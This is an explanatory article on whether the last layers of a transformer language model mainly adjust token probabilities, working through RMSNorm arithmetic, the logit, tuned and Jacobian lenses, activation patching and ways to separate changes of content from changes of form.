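# Do the last layers of a language model mainly adjust token probabilities to fit the context?

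## How a transformer turns hidden states into token probabilities

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token, or small piece of text, that could come next. To produce a chatbot's reply, software repeatedly picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that passes the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, with similar structures but different learned weights. The prediction forms gradually across the stack, and researchers disagree about what the late layers, the second half of the stack, contribute. One hypothesis holds that the content of the output is already settled by then, and that the remaining layers adjust the probabilities to suit grammar, wording and context. Every layer can be described as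 adjusting the probabilities, so judging this hypothesis first requires a little arithmetic.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The pieces of text are called tokens. A token can be a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work on this question, has 50,257, according to *interpreting GPT* by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020). Models split words differently. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a teaching tool for non-experts. So when the answer to a question is "Colosseum", the model's probabilities at the first step are only for the first of those four tokens.

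The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In the largest GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 entries, and each of the 48 layers adds its output to it. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever a layer adds unless a later layer cancels it.

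Each layer has two sublayers. The first, attention, moves information between positions. Each of its several heads weights the hidden states at the current and earlier positions (never later ones) and adds a transformed mixture of them to the stream at the current position. The second sublayer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which some papers call a feed-forward network. It works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the hidden state and multiplies its own fixed output vector by that number. The MLP's output is the sum of the resulting vectors. According to Elhage and colleagues, an MLP usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, which makes 6,400 per layer in the largest GPT-2.

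Neither sublayer works on the raw stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the modern arrangement, with h for the hidden state that enters the layer:

h_mid = h + Attention(norm(h))

h_new = h_mid + MLP(norm(h_mid))

Here "norm" is a normalisation step that brings the vector to a standard size before the sublayer gets it. The usual choice is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. It divides each entry by the root mean square of all the entries and multiplies the result by a learned gain g, one number per entry:

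RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √(average of the squared entries)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Doubling h doubles RMS(h), so RMSNorm's output stays the same. A sublayer therefore computes its update without any information about the length of the stream vector it will be added to. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls this "layernorm blindness" and reports that nearly all the open models in its analysis apply RMSNorm before the sublayers.

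### From the last hidden state to probabilities

After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state one final time and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, by exponentiating each of them and dividing by the total:

z = W · norm(h)

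p(t) = exp(z(t)) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the extra factor cancels in the division. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that logits therefore have no absolute scale, so only the gaps between them affect the probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and a gap of 4 makes it about 55 times as probable. Multiplying every logit by the same number does change the gaps. Halving the logits, for example, halves every gap, which flattens the distribution but doesn't change the tokens' ranking.

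Since the last hidden state is a sum, the logits are sums too. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) both write the logits as an exact total over the model's components, in which the contribution of a component with output c is

W · (g ⊙ c) / RMS(last hidden state)

This lets a researcher calculate, for example, that a neuron added 0.8 to the logit of "Paris". The calculation is exact, but it covers only direct contributions. An early layer may add almost nothing to the logit of the right answer and still be indispensable, because later layers use its output. All the components also share the same divisor, so any one of them can change the weight of the others by making the final vector longer or shorter.

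### Reading, removing and replacing hidden states

In 2020, nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the hidden state after an intermediate layer ℓ.

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W · norm(h_ℓ)

A softmax then gives a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, called a layer reading, and the tokens near the top are that layer's candidates. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) derive the same formula by writing the model's output as a function of h_ℓ plus all later updates, then setting those updates to zero. The logit lens therefore gives the prediction the model would make if every later layer contributed nothing. This prediction may not accurately reflect the information in h_ℓ, and in some models the lens's output makes little sense until close to the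 last layer.

To measure how far a layer reading is from the final output, researchers mostly use the KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same tokens it is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over tokens of P(t) × log(P(t) / Q(t))

The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are equal and grows as Q gives less probability to tokens that are likely under P. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

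A layer reading shows what a hidden state looks like through the unembedding, but not whether the model uses that information. Researchers test this by intervening on the model. One such intervention, ablation, removes a component or replaces its output with a fixed value, either zero or the component's average output over many inputs. Ferrando and colleagues warn that using zeros can push a model into states unlike any it normally reaches, in which case the resulting damage is a poor guide to the component's ordinary role. The logit lens is itself a zero ablation of all the later layers at once.

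Activation patching overwrites activations during one run of the model with activations saved from a run on a different input, rather than with a fixed value (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The example in *PatchLens* uses a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model normally completes with "Rome". When the user copies the hidden state at the word "Tower" after layer 20 from the first run into the same layer of the second, the completion becomes "Paris". The state therefore contained enough information to change the answer to "Paris", even though the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for that state.

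### What a single layer does to a layer reading

With the logit lens in hand one can ask how a layer changes the reading, and the answer is a short derivation. Let h be the hidden state before a layer, u everything the layer adds, and h′ = h + u the state after it. Let z be the old logits according to the lens and z′ the new ones. Then

z′ = W · (g ⊙ (h + u)) / RMS(h′)

Split the sum in two, and multiply and divide the first part by RMS(h):

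z′ = [RMS(h) / RMS(h′)] × [W · (g ⊙ h) / RMS(h)] + W · (g ⊙ u) / RMS(h′)

The second bracket is just z. Writing s for the first bracket and d for the last term gives

z′ = s × z + d

The number s is the ratio of the old vector's norm, or length, to the new one's. The term d is the unembedded update, with one entry per token. Putting both sides through the softmax gives the rule for probabilities:

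p′(t) ∝ p(t)^s × exp(d(t))

where ∝ means that one computes the right-hand side for every token and then divides by the total. The layer raises each old probability to the power s and multiplies it by a factor specific to the token.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) derived a version of this for single neurons in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. They left out normalisation, which is equivalent to setting s = 1. Each neuron then multiplies the probability of every token by exp(activation × score), where the score is fixed for each token. They checked that leaving out normalisation made little difference to which tokens a neuron promotes (a neuron's top 30 tokens with and without it overlapped by 64.5% on average), but this did not test the effect of s, which acts on the whole distribution at once.

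For example, in a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, suppose the reading before a layer gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If s = 1 and the update adds 4 to C's logit and nothing to the others, C's 0.05 is multiplied by the exponential of 4, about 54.6, to give 2.73, while A and B stay at 0.70 and 0.25. Dividing by the total, 3.68, gives new probabilities of about 0.19, 0.07 and 0.74. This one update makes C the most probable token instead of the least. A and B both lose most of their probability, but A is still 2.8 times as probable as B.

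Suppose instead that the update adds nothing to any logit and s = 0.5. We then take the square roots of the probabilities, which are 0.84, 0.50 and 0.22, and divide them by their total to get a reading of about 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. The order is the same, but A's probability is much lower. The third case below combines the two effects.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
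| s = 1, update adds 4 to C | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| s = 0.5, no update to any logit | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| s = 0.5, update adds 4 to C | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

C does better in the last row than in the second because shrinking the old logits reduces A's lead before the update is added. In general, C overtakes A when the update raises C's logit relative to A's by more than s × log(p(A)/p(C)). Here that threshold is 2.64 for s = 1 and 1.32 for s = 0.5.

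A layer that adds nothing cannot change the length of the vector, so the case with s = 0.5 and no update cannot occur literally. A layer can get the same effect by adding an update in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero, which lengthens the vector without favoring any token over another. Stretching h along its own direction does not work, because d exactly offsets the effect of the smaller s on the old logits and the reading stays the same. To halve s in a single layer, an update at right angles to h would have to be about 1.7 times as long as h, which is a lot for one layer. Milder versions occur in real models. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports neurons that work almost entirely through the norm.

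Ordinary layers change s as well. Csordás and colleagues found that the norm of the residual stream grows rapidly with depth in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, so s is typically a little below 1. These factors multiply across layers, so ten layers with s = 0.95 leave about 60% of an early gap between two logits, unless their updates widen it again. Relative to the stream, the updates in that model are fairly steady in size through the first half of the layers, drop sharply around the middle, and grow again in the last few layers. This pattern is suggestive, but the length of an update does not determine its effect on the ranking. A short update in the direction of the right row of the unembedding can change the ranking more than a long one that barely affects the logits.

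KL divergence also doesn't reliably show whether the leading token has changed. Between the old and new readings, it is 1.66 when C takes over and 0.09 when the distribution only flattens (using natural logarithms, with the new distribution as P). But with a vocabulary of realistic size, a token can already lead at 5%, and if it rises to 99%, the KL divergence is about 2.9 even though the leader is the same. A large fall in KL divergence over the late layers can therefore occur whether the model changes its answer or only raises the probability of the answer it already had.

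The rule for probabilities is exact for RMSNorm, apart from a tiny constant that software adds to avoid division by zero. GPT-2 uses an older method, LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean before rescaling. For LayerNorm, the rule holds with standard deviations in place of norms and a small extra term from a learned bias. The rule requires that layers add to a stream the model does not rescale along the way, so it fails for transformers that normalise the sum after each addition. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied a chess-playing network of that type and had to zero the later sublayers, while keeping the later normalisations, to get a usable lens.

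### Why "reshaping probabilities" is too weak a claim

The derivation holds for any update u, whether u comes from the first layer, the last layer, a single sublayer, or the whole second half of the model treated as one update. It also holds whatever the update accomplishes. In an illustration from Geva and colleagues, the reading ranks "cow" first and "dog" third before an MLP update, and "dog" first and "cow" fifth after it. The top prediction has changed to a different animal, but formally the update is still a reweighting of the same list.

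So late layers reshape a probability distribution in every transformer of this kind, and this would be true even if they did all the computation that finds the answer. No experiment could count against it. To make the hypothesis testable, we have to specify what stays fixed while the probabilities change. The natural candidate is content, meaning the fact, answer, person or thing that the output expresses. Form is how the output expresses it, including grammar, spelling, choice of language and token boundaries. The sharper claim is that from some layer onward, updates mostly shift probability between forms of the same content, or raise or lower that content's total probability, and rarely make different content the most probable.

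In the worked example, whether the jump from 0.05 to 0.74 in a late layer fits the hypothesis depends on which tokens A and C are. If A is "Paris" and C is "Rome", the jump is evidence against the hypothesis. If A is "Paris" and C is "paris", in a text typed without capitals, the hypothesis predicts the jump.

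## Where the claim comes from and what it predicts

The hypothesis got its present form from *interpreting GPT*, the blog post that introduced the logit lens. In it, nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2 on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top candidate for the next token at every second layer. The model usually had what nostalgebraist called a "pretty good guess" around the middle layers, and the later layers seemed to refine these guesses in light of one another.

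The readings tended to change with depth from nonsense to words of the right part of speech or register, and then to better guesses, though some tokens skipped a phase. Many early guesses were wrong but sensible. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", one early candidate was "oreceptor", which was later replaced by the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the candidate was "million" at first and a comma at the end, but the abstract has "billion".

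nostalgebraist also took the token that the model finally ranked first and plotted its rank at every layer. In most cases it was close to the top by the middle layers, even if another token was still ahead of it. The KL divergence between the final output and the layer readings dropped sharply after the first layer and then declined smoothly. At a commenter's suggestion, nostalgebraist then measured the divergence from the input as well. The jump after the first layer was still there but far smaller, and the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. GPT-2 therefore does not discard its input as abruptly as the first plots suggested.

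The post came with caveats. nostalgebraist chose "lens" because the method extracts only some of what a hidden state holds. A model could do the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating the hidden state at each layer, and the lens output would then make no sense. The plots cover a handful of passages, and in one of them a repeated rare word becomes the top prediction only in the very last layers. The plots also compare each layer with the model's final output, so a reading can converge smoothly on a wrong answer, as it did with the comma after "175".

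nostalgebraist explained the gradual change partly by the residual stream, which makes it easy for a layer to leave most of the vector alone, and partly by weight decay. Weight decay is a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and it makes many small changes cheaper than one large one. A single change of size 1 costs 1, while ten changes of size 0.1 cost 0.1 in total. This is a good reason to expect small steps, but not a reason to expect the late steps to concern form. The same penalty would also encourage a model to spread the retrieval of a fact over many layers.

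Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) had published essentially the same technique a few months earlier, in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* They used BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words instead of continuing a text. When they fed it complete sentences and applied its output layer to every hidden layer, most intermediate layers gave back the input words with more than 80% accuracy in most versions of the model. BERT's output for an unmasked word is usually the same word, so the technique doesn't show a prediction forming. It revealed much more in GPT-2, because GPT-2 has to turn each token into a prediction of the next one.

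### Iterative inference

The idea that successive layers improve a single estimate is older than the transformer and comes from image recognition. Residual networks, like transformers, have layers that add their outputs to a running sum. Researchers had found that deleting almost any one layer of a residual network did little harm, while deleting any layer of VGG, a 15-layer network without the running sum, raised its error on a ten-category test to around 90%, which is chance. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, argued that the residual networks' robustness is hard to explain if every layer builds a new level of representation out of the previous one. They proposed instead that groups of layers refine their estimates of the same features.

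Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the idea a precise form. Let F(h) be what a layer adds to the hidden state h, and let L be the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. If F(h) is small, then

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∇L(h)

where ∇L(h) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the left-hand side, so it favours layers whose output points the other way, downhill. In the image networks they tested, the cosine between F(h) and ∇L(h) was consistently negative, especially in the higher layers. The lower layers changed the representation much more, and removing them could do serious damage.

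They also looked at borderline pictures, for which a shift of less than 10% in probability would flip the classification. Near the top of the network, a single layer often corrected a sizeable share of these. An image classifier has no grammar or wording to adjust, so any change in its top class is a change of content, such as from "cat" to "dog". Iterative inference is therefore a weaker claim than the hypothesis about late layers. It requires small steps that lower the loss but doesn't specify what they change.

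*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) credits the logit lens with reviving the idea of iterative inference. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) gives the version now common for transformers, in which each layer improves the prediction by making a small update to the residual stream. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest but consistent accuracy gains from running some layers of a trained model more than once. These gains fit iterative inference, but if anything, they suggest that the extra passes changed some answers.

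### Four claims in one

Saying that late layers adjust a guess already made amounts to four claims, and each can fail without the others.

- Timing: the token that the model finally ranks first is already a leading candidate before the late layers begin.
- Kind: the changes that late layers make concern form, not content.
- Source: late layers bring in no fact, copied word or computed result that was missing at that position.
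- Extent: the other claims hold for a stated part of the stack, which could be the last layer, the final layers (roughly the last tenth) or the whole second half.

Measuring when a token starts leading requires a cutoff for "leading", such as top one or top five, and the result can depend on the cutoff. In a multiple-choice question with options A to D, all four letters can be in the top five before the model has started to choose between them. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly this pattern. In its results, the options reach the top ranks in the first half of the model, and the model chooses between them in the second half. This would count as a success for the hypothesis under a top-five cutoff, but often not under a top-one cutoff.

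The phrase "at that position" can change whether source holds. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, from 2026, describes how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", MLPs look up facts about him, including "basketball" and "Chicago", before the text has mentioned a sport. Attention then moves the relevant fact to "of", where the model makes its prediction. If this happens in a late layer, source fails at "of", even though the model retrieved the fact much earlier. Someone who only checks whether the fact is anywhere in the model by the halfway point will conclude that source holds.

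The prediction about timing can also hold when the one about source fails. "Basketball" might be a leading candidate at "of" simply because it is a common sport, with the fact about Jordan arriving later and adding support for it. A hidden state might also contain the fact in a form that a lens fails to turn into the right token. The timing prediction would then appear to fail even though the source prediction holds.

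In the largest GPT-2, the three versions of the claim cover one layer, about five layers and 24 layers. Csordás and colleagues make the claim for roughly the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, though the last few layers behave differently on some of their measures. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) leaves the last two layers out of its analysis of reasoning because it treats late layers as a gradual readout of the prediction, a view for which it cites earlier work. Evidence that justifies leaving two layers out of an analysis may be far too weak to support a claim about half the model.

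### Sorting changes into content and form

The claim about kind is the hardest of the four to test because someone has to decide which changes count as form, and while many are easy to classify, some common ones aren't.

| Leading token before → after | Content or form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "7" → "seven" | Form | Same number |
| "gastric" → "stomach" | Form | Same organ, different wording |
| "Paris" → "Париж" | Form | Same city, in Cyrillic script |
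| "big" → "large" | Usually form | But a "big sister" is not a "large sister" |
| "a" → "an" | Form, but it may reflect content | The choice depends on the next word |
| "later" → "earlier" | Content | Opposite meanings |
| "yes" → "no" | Content | The answer reverses |
| "Paris" → "the" | Unclear | The text may continue "the city of Paris" |

After "For lunch she ate", a model that is going to write "apple" needs "an" first, and one that is going to write "pear" needs "a". If "an" becomes more probable than "a" in a late layer, that layer may have adjusted the article to fit a noun chosen earlier, or it may have helped change the noun from "pear" to "apple". A researcher can't tell which from the articles alone and has to check whether the earlier hidden state already encoded "apple".

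"Yes" and "no" raise the opposite problem. They are the same part of speech, fit the same place in a sentence and often sit next to each other near the top of a reading, so swapping them looks like a minor reordering. In Gupta and colleagues' sentiment task for Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, the readings favoured "positive" on average up to the last layer. If the final answer is "negative", the late layers have reversed the answer's meaning by swapping two tokens that were already leading candidates.

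Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tried an early version of this sorting by hand. In their 16-layer model, trained on Wikipedia text, about a third of the final predictions were already in place within the bottom few layers. They then examined 100 cases in which the last layer's MLP changed the most probable token. The new token was semantically distant from the old one in 66 cases ("people" became "same") and related in 34 ("gastric" became "stomach", "later" became "earlier"). These are not counts of changes to content and form, because related words can have opposite meanings and distant words can begin sentences that say the same thing. The 66 distant changes are therefore weaker evidence than they appear against the claim that even the last layer alone mainly adjusts form. The sample also excludes the vast majority of tokens,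 for which the top prediction stayed the same.

### What "mainly" could mean

The simplest measure is a share of tokens, such as the decision flip rate used by Gupta and colleagues, which is the percentage of tokens whose top prediction at a given layer differs from the final one. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. It separates "fixes", where a layer turns a wrong prediction into a right one, from "breaks", where the reverse happens. Fixes outnumber breaks in the later layers, which the paper presents as evidence of refinement. That is a fair use of the word, but a fix may well change the content of the prediction.

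Counting tokens also favours the hypothesis, because many tokens are easy to predict. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a third of Pythia-6.9B's final predictions, and Gupta and colleagues found that function words such as "the" and "of" are, on average, predicted correctly at earlier layers than other tokens.

Csordás and colleagues use the overlap between top-five lists alongside KL divergence, which reflects how much the probabilities change. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true next token, so it also reflects changes in that probability. Belrose and colleagues report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, and find that it falls with each successive layer.

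These measures can give very different answers. Suppose that for 95 tokens out of 100, the correct token leads at the halfway point with a probability of 0.6 and ends at 0.9. For the other five, the correct token starts at 0.001 and also ends at 0.9. The late layers therefore produce a new answer for only 5% of tokens. But those five tokens account for 47% of the total fall in loss, and for 58% of the total KL divergence between the halfway readings and the final outputs (if the wrong tokens keep their proportions to one another). The claim that the late layers mainly adjust probabilities is clearly right if measured by share of tokens, but doubtful by the other two measures.

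KL divergence can also be small when the model's top answer reverses. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.52 to 0.46 and that of "no" rises from 0.46 to 0.52, the KL divergence is only about 0.007. Any measure that treats tokens as unrelated labels would give the same value if "big" and "large" swapped those probabilities instead.

Research on multiple-choice questions offers a way around this. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that words for the same concept, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability, so a model can favour the right concept and still rank a wrong answer first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) describes a prediction that avoids this problem by adding up the probabilities of all the synonyms of each option and picking the option with the highest total.

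The same grouping works for layer readings. Put tokens with the same content in one group, and let P be the final output and Q an earlier reading. The KL divergence then splits exactly into two parts:

KL(P‖Q) = KL between the group totals + sum over groups G of P(G) × KL within G

The between-group part measures change in content, and the within-group part measures change in form. Suppose a reading gives "Paris" 0.50, "paris" 0.10 and "Rome" 0.40, and the final output gives them 0.08, 0.82 and 0.10. The total KL divergence is 1.44. About 0.23 comes from the shift from Rome to Paris and 1.21 from the switch to lower case, so 84% of the change is in form.

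The groups are hard to draw up in practice, because synonyms depend on context and a token that is only the start of a word may fit several groups at once. A researcher would also need a lens good enough to trust the earlier reading. Still, comparing groups is much closer to what the hypothesis asserts than a KL divergence over raw tokens.

### Four views of the late layers

There are four main views of what late layers do.

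- Refinement: by about the middle of the stack the model has a good guess at the next token, and a lens can read it. The remaining layers adjust the probabilities around that guess to fit grammar, wording and context.
- Conversion: for much of the stack the hidden state carries concepts that are not yet tied to a particular word. Late layers turn these concepts into the next token, which may be missing from the candidates until close to the end.
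- Confidence: late layers suppress competing candidates and set how sharply the probabilities concentrate on the leaders. They change how sure the model is more often than they change its answer.
- Content: late layers still retrieve facts, copy words from earlier in the text and finish computations. For some tokens, the answer is not present at the position of the prediction until they have done so.

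Refinement, conversion and confidence can all be true of one model, at different depths or even in the same layer. Lad and colleagues propose that layers past the halfway point turn semantic features into predictions and the last layer sharpens the result, but they warn that these stages can overlap. Even the content view is compatible with the others if "mainly" means "for most tokens", since late layers could refine the predictions for nineteen tokens and add content for the twentieth. It does conflict with any claim that late layers never add content. Refinement and conversion also conflict for any given token. The content may be settled by the halfway point on both views, but only refinement predicts that the token itself is already a leading candidate by then.

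Much of the disagreement is about lenses. If a lens reading halfway through the model doesn't show "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in the city of", supporters of the conversion view can say that the state holds Rome in a form the lens can't read. On the content view, the model may not have retrieved it yet. Different lenses also give different results. Csordás and colleagues see logit-lens readings start to converge on the output around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic paper, uses the Jacobian lens, which first applies a layer's average linear effect on present and future outputs. It finds that agreement with the next token rises steeply only in the final few layers.

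The accounts also differ in how many layers they include. The Anthropic paper places the switch to the imminent output about 92% of the way up, which would leave about four layers in a 48-layer model. The broadest version of refinement would include 24.

The views also predict different results when someone removes the late layers and decodes the remaining state. On the refinement view, the model should still tend towards Rome, perhaps misspelled or clumsily phrased. On the confidence view, "Rome" should usually still come first, but with a probability that is too high or too low. On the conversion view, the output may be useless even though the state contains the answer, and a better decoder should then recover it. If late layers supply the content, no decoder should recover Rome from that position unless it works out the answer itself.

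## What readings of intermediate layers can and cannot show

Supporters of all four views cite readings of intermediate layers, so the lenses that produce those readings need to be tested first. Researchers mainly use the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. On the same prompt, the layer at which an answer first appears can differ between lenses by a fifth of the model's depth or more. The lenses also err in different directions, and each error makes a different view look better supported than it is.

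### Where the logit lens goes wrong

The logit lens works better on GPT-2, the source of the plots that made it popular, than on some other models. When Belrose and colleagues applied it to GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model with 32 layers, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. nostalgebraist had noticed the problem with GPT-Neo in 2021 and tried running the hidden state through the model's last layer before decoding it, which only partly helped. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT 125M, a small model from Meta, the lens's top candidate is often the token the model has just processed. Taken literally, these readings would imply that the models hold only their input for half of their layers and compute a continuation only in later ones.

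The lens is also biased towards some tokens. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over a large amount of text and did the same for the model's final output. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability as the output does, even if it were less certain at individual positions. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages is 4 to 5 bits at most layers. This means that the lens's average probabilities for the tokens the model predicts are too low by a factor of 16 to 32 (geometric mean). For comparison, the averages for the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although the larger model is 75 times the size of the smaller.

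This bias makes it harder to show that late layers adapt the probabilities to the context. If the lens underrates "the" by a factor of 16 at layer 20 on every text, the probability of "the" has to rise between layer 20 and the output. The rise looks like an adjustment for grammar, but it is the same for every text. Belrose and colleagues argue that a rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction that an observer can predict, whereas anyone who knows the lens's bias could make money by betting against its early readings.

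The logit lens is biased partly because it sets all later updates to zero. If the later layers add roughly the same vector on every input, the model can rely on that vector as a constant, but the lens leaves it out. The layout of the hidden states also changes with depth, and the lens applies a decoder made for the final layout to every layer. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of Pythia 12B's hidden states, which record how the entries vary together. Two entries with enormous variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. Without them, similarity between layers declines steadily with distance, and the final layer often differs sharply from the ones before it.

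The logit lens can miss information that an intermediate state already contains. Suppose the state has two entries, and the unembedding ignores the first, gives "Rome" a logit equal to the second, and gives "Paris" the negative of the second. (Normalisation is left out because it would only complicate the arithmetic.) After layer 20, the state is (2, 0) on a prompt about Rome and (−2, 0) on a prompt about Paris, so the logit lens gives each city 50% on both prompts. Layer 30 then adds the first entry to the second, so (2, 0) becomes (2, 2) and "Rome" jumps to 98%. The states for the two prompts already differed after layer 20, and layer 30 only copied that difference into the entry that the unembedding uses.

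Changes in logit-lens readings across the last layers vary from model to model. DoLa, a method for getting more factual answers, compares logit-lens probabilities across layers. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested it on models outside the original DoLa study and found that they lack the layer patterns it relies on. A late jump in one model's logit-lens readings is therefore poor evidence about transformers in general.

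### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to fix these faults. It puts the hidden state through an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) before the usual decoding:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Each layer has its own A and b, which initially change nothing, so the tuned lens starts out identical to the logit lens. Training on ordinary text adjusts A and b to reduce the KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's output at each position, while the model's own weights stay frozen. This takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of lenses takes less than an hour to train on a server with eight GPUs.

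The vector b replaces the constant that the logit lens leaves out, and the matrix A changes the coordinates. In the two-entry example, A could copy the first entry into the second, and the tuned lens would then give "Rome" at layer 20. The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the true next token, which removes the incentive to learn facts that the model lacks. If the model is going to answer "Madrid", training rewards the lens for predicting "Madrid", even if that answer is wrong.

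The tuned lens is much less biased than the logit lens and has lower perplexity across the models of up to 20 billion parameters that Belrose and colleagues tested. The choice of lens can even reverse a conclusion. For questions from multiple-choice tasks, they compared the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer stopped changing with the point in training at which the model had settled on its answer. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks in their table, meaning that questions the model learned later in training also tended to settle at later layers. With the logit lens, the correlation was weaker on eight of the tasks and negative on two. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, it was −0.34, against 0.59 with the tuned lens.

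The tuned lens's predictions can approach the final output smoothly on average even if the prediction for each token changes abruptly, so the smooth average curve that people often cite in favour of refinement doesn't establish it. If a model retrieved the answer for a tenth of tokens at layer 20, for another tenth at layer 21, and so on up to layer 29, each token's prediction would jump in a single layer, while the average would improve in a straight line. The curve measures how well an affine map can predict the output from each layer, which should improve with depth under all four views.

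### Does the tuned lens supply the prediction itself?

A more serious worry is that a lens trained to imitate the final output may learn lookups that the model does only in later layers. Suppose the first entry in the two-entry example stands for the Colosseum instead of Rome, and the model looks up the city at layer 30. The numbers stay the same, so the tuned lens still learns to copy the first entry into the second. That copying is now the lookup, and the lens gives "Rome" at layer 20, ten layers before the model has retrieved it. An affine map can't learn every lookup a transformer can, but for a hidden state with 5,000 entries, A has 25 million adjustable numbers per layer, which leaves room for a lot of associations.

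*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a possible example of this. On a prompt that requires Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars and then give its colour, the Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way up the model. According to the paper, the tuned lens detects early what kind of token the answer will be and then outputs the most likely token of that kind. If so, it might well give "red" for Neptune too, so a prompt about Neptune would be a good test.

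The paper found that in the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from b, which is the same for every input. Without b, the two lenses give nearly identical readings there. The tuned lens's better scores at those depths therefore reflect which tokens are common overall, and are little evidence of what the model will predict for a particular input.

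Belrose and colleagues anticipated the worry and ran two causal checks. In the first, they searched for the direction in the hidden state whose erasure changes the lens's output most, then for the next most important direction orthogonal to it, and so on. (To erase a direction, they replaced the state's component along it with the average value.) They then erased each direction inside the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

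The second check is whether the lens's output changes in the same way as the model's. In Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues replaced the part of the hidden state along a layer's ten most important directions with the corresponding part from another text. They then compared the resulting shifts in the lens's and the model's probabilities. The shifts were more similar at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

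These checks make it unlikely that the tuned lens relies on correlations the model doesn't use, but they don't show that the prediction already exists at the layer being read. A direction passes if it contributes to the answer, even if later layers still have to compute that answer. For example, erasing the Colosseum entry would remove "Rome" from both the lens's reading and the model's output, whether the model looks up the city before layer 20 or after it.

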